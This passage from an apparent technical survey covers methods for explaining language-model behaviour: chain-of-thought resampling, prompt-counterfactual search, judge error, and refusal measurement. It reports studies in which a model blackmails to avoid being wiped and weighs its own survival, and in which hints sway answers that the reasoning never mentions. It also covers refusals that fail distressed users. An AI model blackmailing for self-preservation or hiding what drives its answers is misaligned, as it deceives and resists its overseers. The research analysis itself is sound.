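Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about whether self-preservation plays a role in current models. They examined only the model's text, which may not match its internal representations. The prompt also stays the same in every run, so removing a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in place. Those emails could have the same influence whether or not the model comments on them. The experiment shows that stating the motive makes little difference, but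 it does not show that the motive is absent.

### Replacements that the model would write itself

Earlier studies often tested a chain of thought by inserting handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues compared this with on-policy replacement, in which the model itself generates the substitute by continuing from the same preceding text. They sampled many candidates and kept those that expressed the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. For comparison, they inserted sentences from other models and from the same model's chains of thought in other runs.

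In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly changed the final outcome very little. On-policy replacements had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour entirely. The immediate effects on the text around the insertion were less clear-cut:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Maths: no effect | Maths: change of plan |
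|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| On-policy replacement | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

The model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones in the blackmail scenario, but more than three times as often in maths problems. The advantage of on-policy replacement therefore depends on the task, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge.

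In slides about the work, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an inserted sentence as "not me" or "not relevant", and so ignore or overwrite it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the "not me" explanation in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They edited the chains of four large open models and asked the models whether anyone had changed the chains. The models usually did only slightly better than guessing, even when the edit removed the second half of the chain or replaced it with another model's. They were no better at spotting changes to their own chains than to other models' chains.

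Relevance seems to better explain why the handwritten sentences had little effect. One of those in the blackmail experiment was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which doesn't refer to anything in particular. An on-policy sentence, "However, that's speculative", came directly after a speculative idea about using someone's passcode, and the model dropped the idea. A vague remark can have little effect on what a model writes next even if the model doesn't recognise it as foreign.

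### Influence spread over many sentences

Some influences on a model's answer never appear in its chain of thought. If a prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is B, a model may choose B more often without mentioning the professor. Macar and colleagues used resampling to find where in the chain such a hint takes effect. They selected 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint towards a wrong answer made the model give that answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question *without* the hint, followed by the first sentence of that chain, then the first two sentences, and so on, and had it finish the response 100 times from each point.

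The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the transplanted part grew, with no single turning point. The informative part is the gradual shape, because the rate had to rise by the end when every chain ended in the hinted answer, and it would also rise for a chain that reached the same answer without a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices about which fact to recall or whether to double-check. Across all their chains, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint.

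They found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3 8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, based on a résumé that stayed the same while the name suggested a Black or White man or woman. For each of eight résumés and each type of name, they generated 500 chains and resampled once from every sentence. One run per sentence is far too few to measure that sentence's effect, so they grouped sentences with similar meanings into clusters and averaged over each cluster $C$:

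$$\mathrm{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\big]$$

For one résumé, a sentence saying that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. For another, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised it by 7.5 points, perhaps because it distinguished an interview from a job offer. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the outcome.

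Some sentences seem to have the opposite of the expected effect. "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance of an interview for four of the eight résumés. This can happen because a sentence's effect is measured relative to what else the model might have written at that point. If the model has just noted that the candidate is very senior, the alternative may be a firmer objection.

Sentences that favoured an interview appeared more often in chains about Black women than in chains about White men, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision, on average. That figure may be too high, because a regression can attribute the effect to any sentence that accompanies the decision, including ones like "Therefore, the answer is no". Still, the results suggest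 that the names affected the decision largely through the content of the reasoning, even though race and gender almost never appeared in the chains as reasons.

### What a decision point explains

A decision point shows where an outcome became likely, given the text before it. When GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia" rather than "Robin", that choice settled its answer about the actress. But resampling cannot show why "Mia" had a good chance of being sampled. Perhaps the model had learned to associate Mia Sara with June 19, her actual birthday. Testing that would require changing the date in the question, because resampling keeps the date the same.

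The tendency towards an outcome can also exist before the model writes anything. In Du and colleagues' maths experiments, 24 percent of responses were likely to be correct from the first step onwards, and turning on the thinking mode increased that share to 61 percent. Such responses may contain no decision point. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could accurately predict an agent's final action before it had written any reasoning.

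Such predictions don't prove that the outcome is already decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that probes read the eventual answer best in some tests and the candidate answer the model was about to mention in others. It concludes that neither a high nor a low reading is enough to establish when a decision was made. An outcome can be predictable because the prompt makes it likely, even though some runs end differently. Resampling measures how often that happens.

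A step may be necessary even if its measured importance is zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. The answer depends on each intermediate result, but if the model rewrites a step, it will produce an equivalent one and the outcome will not change. The step scores zero because the outcome was not decided there.

Gradual influence is even harder to locate. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the model in thinking mode reached its wrong answers gradually in 59 percent of cases and suddenly in 24 percent. Suppose a chain raises the probability of an answer from 40 to 100 percent over 60 sentences, by one point each. With 100 continuations per sentence, the standard error is up to five points, so no single step would be detectable. A search for the biggest jump would still return a sentence, but probably because of noise. The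 investigator could establish the total rise by comparing the beginning of the chain with the end.

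## Searching the prompt for what causes a kind of output

To find out which part of a prompt makes a refusal likely, an investigator has to edit the prompt and check whether refusals become rarer. If an outcome map sorts every reply into "refuses" or "doesn't refuse", the foil is every reply that doesn't refuse, so the investigator doesn't have to list the alternative texts.

But the second group mixes different kinds of output. After an edit, the chatbot might answer the question about ibuprofen, answer a different question, or write nonsense, and all three would count as "doesn't refuse".

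### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals, Sedoc and Provost (2025), in *What If the Prompt Were Different?*, proposed counterfactual explanations, like the smaller loan in the credit-scoring example, for text generators. In their longer 2026 paper, Goethals and colleagues call these prompt-counterfactual explanations and describe four obstacles, with a way around each:

1. Existing methods look for a change in a single decision, but a generated text is not a single decision. They therefore add a classifier after the model and treat the two as one system, which takes a prompt and returns a label or score. The classifier sees only the output, not the prompt.
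2. Most existing methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, whereas order and grammar matter in a prompt. The investigator chooses which units to edit, such as words, sentences or whole documents.
3. A removed unit needs a replacement. Their usual underscores show the model that something is hidden there.
4. The same prompt can produce different outputs. They run each prompt many times and combine the classifier's results into one number, such as an average score or the share of outputs with the property.

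In their introductory example, GPT-2 received the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. A sentiment classifier rated most of the stories negative but some positive, so we can't say that "horrible" switches the sentiment from positive to negative. They therefore ask which words keep the *average* sentiment below zero. Without "horrible" the average rises above zero, so "horrible" is an explanation, even though GPT-2 still wrote many negative stories without it.

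For a property that the investigator wants less of, let $f(S)$ be the combined score for prompt $S$ and let $\tau$ be the threshold. A set of units $E$ is an explanation if

$$f(S) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad f(S \setminus E) < \tau,$$

where $S \setminus E$ is the prompt with $E$ masked, and if no smaller set inside $E$ would also bring the score below $\tau$. One prompt can have several explanations, and they can differ in length.

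Their search algorithm, PCE-1, works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt a set number of times. Stop if the score doesn't exceed the threshold.
2. Mask each unit in turn, run the edited prompt the same number of times, and record the score.
3. Return each unit whose masking brings the score below the threshold, starting with the lowest score.
4. Combine the remaining units into pairs, then larger sets, and test those. Skip any set that contains an explanation already found.

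The search ends after five explanations or 60 seconds. It needs a limit because a twelve-word headline has 66 pairs of words and 220 triples. Testing the pairs alone, at ten runs each, would require 660 outputs.

### What the case studies found

Goethals and colleagues tried the method on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In the first study, the models continued news headlines into articles, and the classifier PoliticalBiasBERT labelled each article as left, centre or right. The researchers picked headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles, a choice they describe as arbitrary. They ran each prompt ten times and used a threshold of 5/10.

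Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", Llama and OLMo each wrote right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" lowered this to 3 of 10 for Llama. For OLMo, masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" lowered it to 0 of 10, and masking "challenges" or "to" lowered it to 1 of 10. Most explanations in this study were single words.

They then listed the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in headlines. From 21,382 headlines they had not yet analysed, they took the 100 with the most of these words. OLMo's articles for those headlines leaned right 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for 100 random headlines (p = 0.008). When they replaced the listed words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the figure fell to 31.4 percent.

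The comparison with random headlines shows that the words predict right-leaning articles, but a headline with "Netanyahu" also differs in topic from a random one. Replacing the words with synonyms gives better evidence of a causal effect, because it changes the wording and roughly preserves the topic. But there was no control in which other words in the same headlines were replaced with synonyms, so perhaps any rewording would have lowered the rate.

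The sentiment study included such a control, and its results suggest that the worry is justified. The models continued long story prompts, and the search masked whole sentences, typically about two, to bring the average negative sentiment down to zero. In a follow-up with OLMo, the original prompts had an average negative sentiment of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered it to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, which is most of the same reduction. Goethals and colleagues note that the random choice hit a sentence from the explanation in 31.6 percent of cases, which would shrink the gap, and that the model that wrote the paraphrases may tend towards a positive tone.

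The toxicity study examined a much rarer behaviour. It ran each of 1,000 prompts 100 times through both models and searched the prompts that most often led to toxic output, with a threshold of 5/100. "A Florida teacher was suspended last month for forcing a" led to toxic output from OLMo in 24 of 100 runs and from Llama in none. Masking "forcing" lowered OLMo's rate to 1/100.

They also tested whether the explanations could help people find prompts that cause bad behaviour. GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts around five random words. OLMo's outputs were toxic 3.0 percent of the time when the words came from explanations, and 2.3 percent of the time when they came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts. With 100 prompts in each group and the spreads the paper reports, the standard error of this difference is about 2 percentage points, so the result gives no real evidence that the explanations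 helped.

### Searching for a response that contrasts with the original

A prompt-counterfactual explanation concerns how often a kind of output occurs. *CELL your Model* (2024) presents a method that instead starts from one response and looks for a small edit to the prompt that produces a contrasting response. The user decides what counts as a contrast. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit from IBM that includes CELL with four scoring functions. The first checks whether the new response contradicts the original response, the second checks which of the two better answers the original prompt, and the third checks whether the new response still follows from the original prompt. The fourth measures how much the two responses differ, taking into account how much of the prompt changed.

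CELL replaces a run of consecutive words with new text from a smaller language model, so the edited prompt usually still reads like normal English. The simpler of its two search algorithms, m-CELL, is myopic, meaning it picks the next words to change without planning ahead. This is efficient for short prompts but takes too many calls to the model for long ones. With a 300-word document, trying a change at every word would take 300 calls before the search could move on to a second change. The main algorithm therefore keeps the number of calls within a fixed limit and selects which edits to try.

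The edit may not have caused a contrast found this way, because rerunning the original prompt could also give a contrasting response. Suppose it did so 12 percent of the time. A search that tried ten edits, with one response to each, would then find at least one contrast $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or 72 percent, of the time, even if none of the edits had any effect. Rerunning the original prompt as many times as the search runs edited ones would show how often contrasts appear without an edit. The problem should largely disappear at temperature 0.

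A fluent replacement also adds content of its own. If CELL changes "ibuprofen" to "a warm bath" and the pharmacy chatbot then gives advice, the contrast is real, but it may reflect how the chatbot responds to warm baths more than why it refused to discuss ibuprofen.

### How often a search finds a false explanation

Goethals and colleagues run every edited prompt several times, which protects them better against chance than a single response would. But ten runs is a small sample, and the search looks at many of them. They don't calculate how often this produces a false explanation, meaning an edit that scores below the threshold although its true rate is above it. The binomial formula gives the answer:

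$$P(\text{at most } c \text{ of } 10) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{10}{k}\, r^k (1-r)^{10-k}$$

Here $r$ is the true rate of the behaviour after the edit, and $c$ is the highest score that counts as an explanation. The pseudocode requires a score below 5/10, so $c$ is 4. The published results also list edits that scored exactly 5/10, so in practice $c$ seems to have been 5. The table shows the chance of a false explanation under both rules, for one word and for a search over twelve words that all have the same true rate.

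| True rate after masking | One word, 4/10 or lower | Any of twelve, 4/10 or lower | One word, 5/10 or lower | Any of twelve, 5/10 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 7% | 3% | 33% |
| 70% | 5% | 44% | 15% | 86% |
| 60% | 17% | 89% | 37% | over 99% |

If the behaviour is nearly certain whatever the investigator masks, false explanations are rare. If masking leaves the rate at 60 percent, a search over a dozen words will usually find a false explanation. Testing pairs increases the risk because a dozen words form 66 pairs. If no single word passes and every pair leaves the rate at 80 percent, testing all the pairs under the looser rule would still produce at least one false explanation 89 percent of the time, if the time limit allowed that many tests.

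Many of the published explanations are too strong to be accidents of this kind. If the true rate were 60 percent, a score of 0/10 would come up about once in 10,000 tries, but the results contain dozens. The explanations that scored 4/10 or 5/10 are the doubtful ones. For the headline "Iran Launches Attack on Israel, U.S. Downs Drones", Llama's score fell from 10/10 to 5/10 when the search masked "on", "Downs" or "Drones". Some of these effects are probably real, but ten runs are too few to tell which.

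The usual remedy is to test each edit that the search returned on a fresh sample, such as another 100 runs, and ignore its score from the search. An edit with a true rate of 60 percent would score 50/100 or lower only about 3 percent of the time. With five such edits, the chance that at least one scores that low is about 13 percent, so a cautious investigator might use more runs or a stricter cutoff. Fresh runs also give a fairer estimate of the size of the effect, because the lowest of a dozen noisy scores is usually too low. Goethals and colleagues describe no such check for individual explanations. Their experiment with new headlines tests the top 20 words, but only as a group.

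Picking extreme prompts causes a related problem. A headline with a true rate of 60 percent will score 8/10 or higher about 17 percent of the time. A collection of high-scoring headlines will therefore include some lucky ones, whose scores will tend to fall on the next run whatever the edit. PCE-1 reduces this bias by running the original prompt again before the search. But it continues only if the new score exceeds the threshold, which selects for high scores again. A prompt with a true rate of 50 percent passes that test 38 percent of the time, and after an edit that has no effect, it then has a 62 percent chance of scoring 5/10 or lower.

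The selection of headlines may also explain an apparent difference between the models. Goethals and colleagues suggest that Llama could have a stronger conservative bias than OLMo, because it wrote right-leaning articles more often for the same headlines. In the results they print, Llama scored 6/10 or higher on every headline but one, whereas OLMo scored 5/10 or lower on more than half. Choosing the headlines by Llama's scores would also produce this pattern, and the comparison would then be weak evidence of a difference in bias.

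### When masking does more than hide a word

Some of the strongest explanations are words with no political content. OLMo's score for "Israel orders Al Jazeera to close its local operation" fell from 10/10 to 0/10 when the search masked "its". For a headline about a Boeing whistleblower, masking any one of "from", "is", "2nd", "to" or "die" lowered the score from 7/10 to 0/10. Chance can't explain drops this large, so the edits almost certainly changed what OLMo wrote. But it is hard to believe that "its" made the articles lean right.

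The underscore is a more likely cause. A headline with a gap in it looks a bit like a language exercise, so the model may continue it with something other than a news article, which the classifier would have less reason to label as right-leaning. It would then be true that masking "its" removes the behaviour, but misleading to conclude that "its" caused it. Goethals and colleagues report comparable results with a special masking token in place of underscores, but that token also leaves a gap in the sentence.

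Function words can still matter. In the prompt about the Florida teacher, masking the final "a" lowered the toxicity rate from 24/100 to 4/100, perhaps because the model no longer had to immediately name what the teacher had forced.

Damage to the input can also push a model towards one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other. After they removed every noun, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer for 96 to 99 percent of the items in three tests. The OLMo models they tested shifted much less. Removing every noun is far more drastic than masking one word, and choosing a label differs from writing an article, so the study shows only that the risk exists.

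The alternative is to replace words with other words, as CELL does. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, argue that deleting words produces broken text on which a model's predictions are unreliable. They have a language model fill the gaps fluently and leave the other words unchanged. They tested explanations of BERT classifiers on 150 short texts, measuring agreement with the words that people had marked as important. Their agreement scores were 34 to 135 percent higher than those of LIME, a popular method that deletes words at random. But half of the replacements were deliberate attempts to change the label, so what the language model had learned about which words matter may have raised the agreement. Agreement with people also doesn't prove that an explanation is true of the classifier.

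An investigator could separate the two effects by masking several words that should be irrelevant and using the typical drop as the baseline. If masking "its", "to" and "on" each removes half of the right-leaning articles, masking "Netanyahu" has to remove more than half to suggest that the name is a cause. Trying several replacements for the same word would also help, because a word is a better candidate for the cause if the behaviour disappears with most of them.

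### Errors by the judge

The search treats the judge's labels as correct. Goethals and colleagues say they assume a good enough classifier exists, and that whether one does depends on the property being classified. It is uncertain whether one exists for political leaning. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports 51.41 percent accuracy for a 2020 system by Baly and colleagues, whose work Goethals and colleagues cite in connection with PoliticalBiasBERT. That figure isn't for PoliticalBiasBERT itself, but it suggests that the task is difficult.

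If an auditor knows how often the judge errs, a standard formula can correct the rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of outputs that the judge flags. The sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of outputs with the property that the judge flags, and the specificity, $q_0$, is the share of outputs without the property that it does not flag. Suppose a toxicity judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97. If it flags 6 percent of the outputs, the corrected rate is $0.03/0.77$, about 4 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent, the prompt is a candidate for explanation only if the rate is left uncorrected.

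The correction requires people to label some outputs to measure $q_0$ and $q_1$. It also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). A judge that misses most cases is especially unhelpful for rare behaviour, because a near-zero rate from it reveals little about the true rate (*Catching One in Five*, 2026). A masked prompt that scores 0/100 for toxicity may therefore still produce toxic outputs.

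An edit can also change how often the judge errs, which is a more serious problem for a prompt search. Suppose a political classifier has learned to associate the name "Netanyahu" with right-leaning news. If the name is masked in the headline, the model may write an article with the same slant but without the name, and the classifier may then label it "centre". The score falls although the slant hasn't changed. Because the search keeps the edits that lower the score most, it will tend to select such edits. Correcting both rates with the same $q_0$ and $q_1$ wouldn't help, since that assumes the judge errs equally often on both sets of outputs. The auditor would need people to label samples from both the original and edited prompts, preferably without knowing which prompt produced each sample.

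### Changing the threshold changes the explanation

Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that no statistic or threshold is right for every purpose. Someone who wants generally cheerful stories may care about the average sentiment, while someone worried about toxicity may want almost none of it. They also note that requiring a very low chance of very negative dog stories would have led to a different explanation, or to none.

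Their own results show that a small change in the threshold can change which words count as explanations. For the headline "Biden told Bibi U.S. won't support an Israeli counterattack on Iran", OLMo scored 7/10. Masking "Biden" lowered the score to 4/10, and masking "Bibi", "support", "Israeli" or "on" lowered it to 5/10. If 5/10 is low enough, each of these five words is an explanation. If the score has to be below 5/10, as in the pseudocode, only "Biden" is. If it has to be below 4/10, none of the five is, and the search would have to try larger sets of words.

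The choice of statistic can matter just as much. In this invented version of the dog story, a story counts as very negative if its sentiment is below −0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Prompt | Average sentiment | Share of very negative stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.40 | 50% |
| "horrible" masked | 0.10 | 30% |
| "short" masked | −0.05 | 10% |

The explanation is "horrible" if the goal is an average score above zero, but "short" if the goal is to have fewer than 15 percent very negative stories. More runs wouldn't resolve the difference, because the two explanations are for different goals. An investigator who tries several statistics and thresholds and reports only the most striking explanation has in effect run a larger search, with more chances of a false result. Choosing the statistic and threshold before looking at any scores is safer.

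A threshold also hides large effects that fall short of it. If masking a word lowers the refusal rate from 100 to 60 percent, a search with a 50 percent threshold doesn't count the word as an explanation. For the headline "Netanyahu government votes to close Al Jazeera channel in Israel", Llama scored 10/10 and the search found no explanation. Goethals and colleagues suggest that such a failure may indicate that the behaviour comes from the model rather than from the wording of the prompt. But the search could also have run out of time, or several words could each have had a substantial effect without reaching the threshold. Publishing the rate for every masked word, with its margin of error, would let readers tell these cases apart and apply their own threshold.

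## Refusal as the behaviour to be explained

Sentiment and political slant are matters of degree, so an investigator has to set a threshold before explaining them. Refusal seems not to need a threshold, because a chatbot can word a refusal in endless ways but still either answers or doesn't. Each outcome is the natural foil for the other, which makes refusal look like the closest thing a text generator has to a classifier's label.

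In practice, many replies fit neither outcome neatly. The pharmacy chatbot could respond to the question about ibuprofen in any of these ways:

| Reply | Contains words of refusal | Answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't advise on that. Ask your pharmacist." | Yes | No |
| "Some painkillers interfere with blood pressure medicines." | No | Partly |
| "A cold pack may help a sore knee." | No | No |
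| "I can't give medical advice, but ibuprofen is a poor choice with lisinopril." | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't know whether those two interact." | Unclear | No |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted replies by what they delivered, because what a model says it will do often differs from what it does. They gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models complied fully in 17 percent of cases, partly in 4 percent and not at all in 77 percent, and a safety filter blocked the other 2 percent. For specialised advice, the category closest to the pharmacy question, only 47 percent of replies didn't comply.

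Of the replies that didn't comply, 10 percent never directly declined the request, and 39 percent offered a safer alternative. Li and colleagues connect these alternatives with safe completion, an approach that aims to meet the user's underlying need while leaving out harmful details. The more often models respond this way, the less accurately a split between "refuses" and "answers" will describe their behaviour.

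Researchers define refusal differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) treats general information without specific guidance as a kind of refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also counts an answer without the actionable details as a refusal, but counts a disclaimer followed by those details as compliance.

The measured refusal rate can depend heavily on which responses count as refusals. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. Direct refusals made up 29.1 percent of the responses. Including indirect refusals, such as answers to a modified task, raises the rate to 30.2 percent. Adding off-topic or empty responses raises it to 31.5 percent, and then adding partial answers raises it to 47.3 percent.

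The same choice can decide whether a prompt edit counts as an explanation. Suppose deleting the customer's age turns most of the pharmacy chatbot's flat refusals into partial answers. The edit has almost no effect if partial answers count as refusals, but the age looks like the main cause if they don't. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses a scale that would show the change either way. It records whether a reply provides none of the requested content, an alternative, part of the requested content or all of it, and, separately, whether any content came before the model declined.

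Some refusals come from a provider's content filter rather than the model. Weidener and colleagues count these blocks as direct refusals, whereas Li and colleagues set them aside. In a separate test with 15 clearly harmful prompts, every refusal that Weidener and colleagues recorded for Anthropic's models was a filter block. An investigator can still explain the whole system's behaviour by editing the prompt, but a blocked request leaves no refusal text to resample or replay.

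### How far judges agree

Researchers often report agreement between judges as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Judges usually agree well on whether a reply complies, but less well on finer distinctions. Li and colleagues' language-model judge matched the human labels for full, partial or no compliance on 95 of 100 replies ($\kappa = 0.86$). Agreement was lower on whether a refusal provided a safer alternative ($\kappa = 0.61$). The two people who labelled these replies agreed perfectly about compliance, but they had co-written the paper and worked on the definitions together.

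*PsychoSafe* (2026) also reports that two human annotators agreed more on whether a response refused ($\kappa$ = 0.85) than on how well it drew on psychology ($\kappa$ = 0.20). In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), annotators disagreed about replies such as requests for clarification, corrections of a question's premise, and statements of a limitation followed by partial help.

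Merging categories can make a judge look more accurate. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found higher accuracy when it combined partial and full compliance, because confusing the two no longer counted as an error.

A simpler way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". In a test on 50 responses, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that this caught only 36 percent of refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84 percent. The phrase search flagged no non-refusals, while the classifier flagged 12 percent of them. Phrase matching is especially risky in a search for explanations, because an edit that only changes how the model words its refusals can appear to stop them.

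Weidener and colleagues used three language models as judges. All three gave different labels in 257 of 12,684 cases, and the final label was some type of refusal or non-response in 256 of these. They conclude that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal. But they settled these ties by recording the most restrictive label. Only two of the five possible labels are forms of compliance, so any three different labels include at least one refusal or non-response. The final label therefore can't show whether one of the judges thought the model had complied. These cases were only 2 percent of the total, so they could hardly change the overall refusal rate.

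### Refusing and not knowing

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tells its judge to count "I don't know" as a complete refusal. But declining for lack of knowledge, often called abstention, has different causes from declining because of a rule. If the pharmacy chatbot doesn't know how ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril, adding the drug's leaflet to the prompt may produce an answer. If the operator has told the chatbot not to give medical advice, the leaflet should make little difference. The reply may not reveal which cause applies. In Li and colleagues' study, 23 percent of refusals gave no reason.

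Grouping refusals with other outcomes can also hide large differences between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave three small models 784 factual questions and sorted their responses into correct answers, refusals and confabulations (confident wrong answers). All three models answered 30 to 32 percent correctly, so they look nearly identical if refusals count as wrong answers. But on questions about events after their training data ended, Llama 3.2 3B refused in 97.5 percent of the cases where it didn't answer correctly, while Qwen3 1.7B refused in only 37 percent and confabulated in the rest.

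The merged category also inflated a finding about what the models represent internally. Kazei trained a probe to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its answer would be correct. On one standard set of questions, the probe for Llama was 24.9 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from the question alone. After Kazei removed the refusals, the advantage fell to 20.8 points. On a second set, it fell from 21.3 to 17.7 points. The main finding survived, but about a sixth of the apparent signal about correctness was really a signal that the model was about to refuse.

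Even with three categories, it can be hard to tell an abstention from a false statement. Kazei's judge, which was Qwen3 1.7B itself, labelled the reply "As of February 2025, there is no United States Attorney General" a refusal. The reply could be read as an admission that the model's knowledge ended earlier, but as written it is false. When a Google model with web search regraded the answers, it agreed with the first judge on 87 percent of them ($\kappa = 0.78$), but it reclassified 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers.

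### When refusing does the harm

Studies of refusal mostly use harmful requests, where declining is usually the right response. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) instead studied posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Someone who expresses distress is usually looking for support, so refusing to engage can harm them.

The study tested eight models and counted three kinds of response as failures to engage: explicit refusals, referrals elsewhere that didn't respond to what the person had written, and sympathy that would fit almost any post. On Reddit posts, Phi-4-mini explicitly refused 9.2 percent of the time but failed to engage 21.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini never explicitly refused, but it failed to engage 3.3 percent of the time. An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would miss the GPT-4o-mini responses that need explaining.

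The narrow measure can also exaggerate the effect of a prompt edit. When Goel and colleagues added labels describing the signs of distress in each post, Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals fell from 9.2 to 1.9 percent. The broader rate fell only from 21.5 to 18.6 percent, which was not statistically significant. A rise in the other two ways of not engaging offset more than half of the drop in explicit refusals.

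A lower refusal rate also didn't guarantee better responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same labels cut the broader refusal rate from 12.9 to 1.2 percent. But the share of replies with at least one problem on a 29-item checklist, such as missing signs of danger or giving inaccurate information, rose from 55.5 to 71.8 percent. When a response protocol developed by clinicians replaced the labels, Llama refused 1.4 percent of the time and only 2.6 percent of its replies had a flagged problem.

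The protocol may improve scores partly because it tells the model to acknowledge the danger, and the checklist penalises replies that miss it. A language model applied the checklist, and Goel and colleagues caution that the checklist can't show whether the responses would help people in a crisis. Still, the results show that "doesn't refuse" can include both harmful and supportive replies. Someone who wants to know why a model refused rather than responded well needs the narrower foil of a good response.

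### Does the chain of thought affect the outcome?

A reasoning model's refusal may already follow from the prompt, or it may depend on the chain of thought the model happens to write. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested this on four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (revised 2026). They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five standard test sets, and added 500 borderline prompts for this comparison because some models refused so often. For each prompt, each model wrote five chains of thought and then five responses to each chain. Language models have a partly separable internal representation of refusal, though Yamaguchi and colleagues found it less cleanly separable in reasoning models.

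A judge gave each response a compliance score:

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and convincing the response is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences in answer quality therefore add to the variation in scores even when the model never refuses. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was also one of the four models studied.

If the chain affects the outcome, scores should vary less among responses to the same chain than among all responses to the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues give an example with two chains, in which every response to one chain scores 0 and every response to the other scores 1. The standard deviation is 0 within each chain but 0.5 across all the responses.

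The law of total variance expresses the same idea. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and for a score $S$ and a chain $C$ it divides into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid C)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid C]\big)$$

The first part is the variation within a chain, and the second is the variation between the chains' average scores. The table applies the formula to two equally likely chains whose responses each score either 0 or 1.

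| Average score, chain 1 | Average score, chain 2 | Total variance | Within chains | Between chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the top row, the chain completely determines the outcome. In the bottom row, it makes no difference.

Yamaguchi and colleagues report standard deviations, averaged over the prompts, rather than variances:

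| Model | Average score | Standard deviation for the prompt | Standard deviation with the chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

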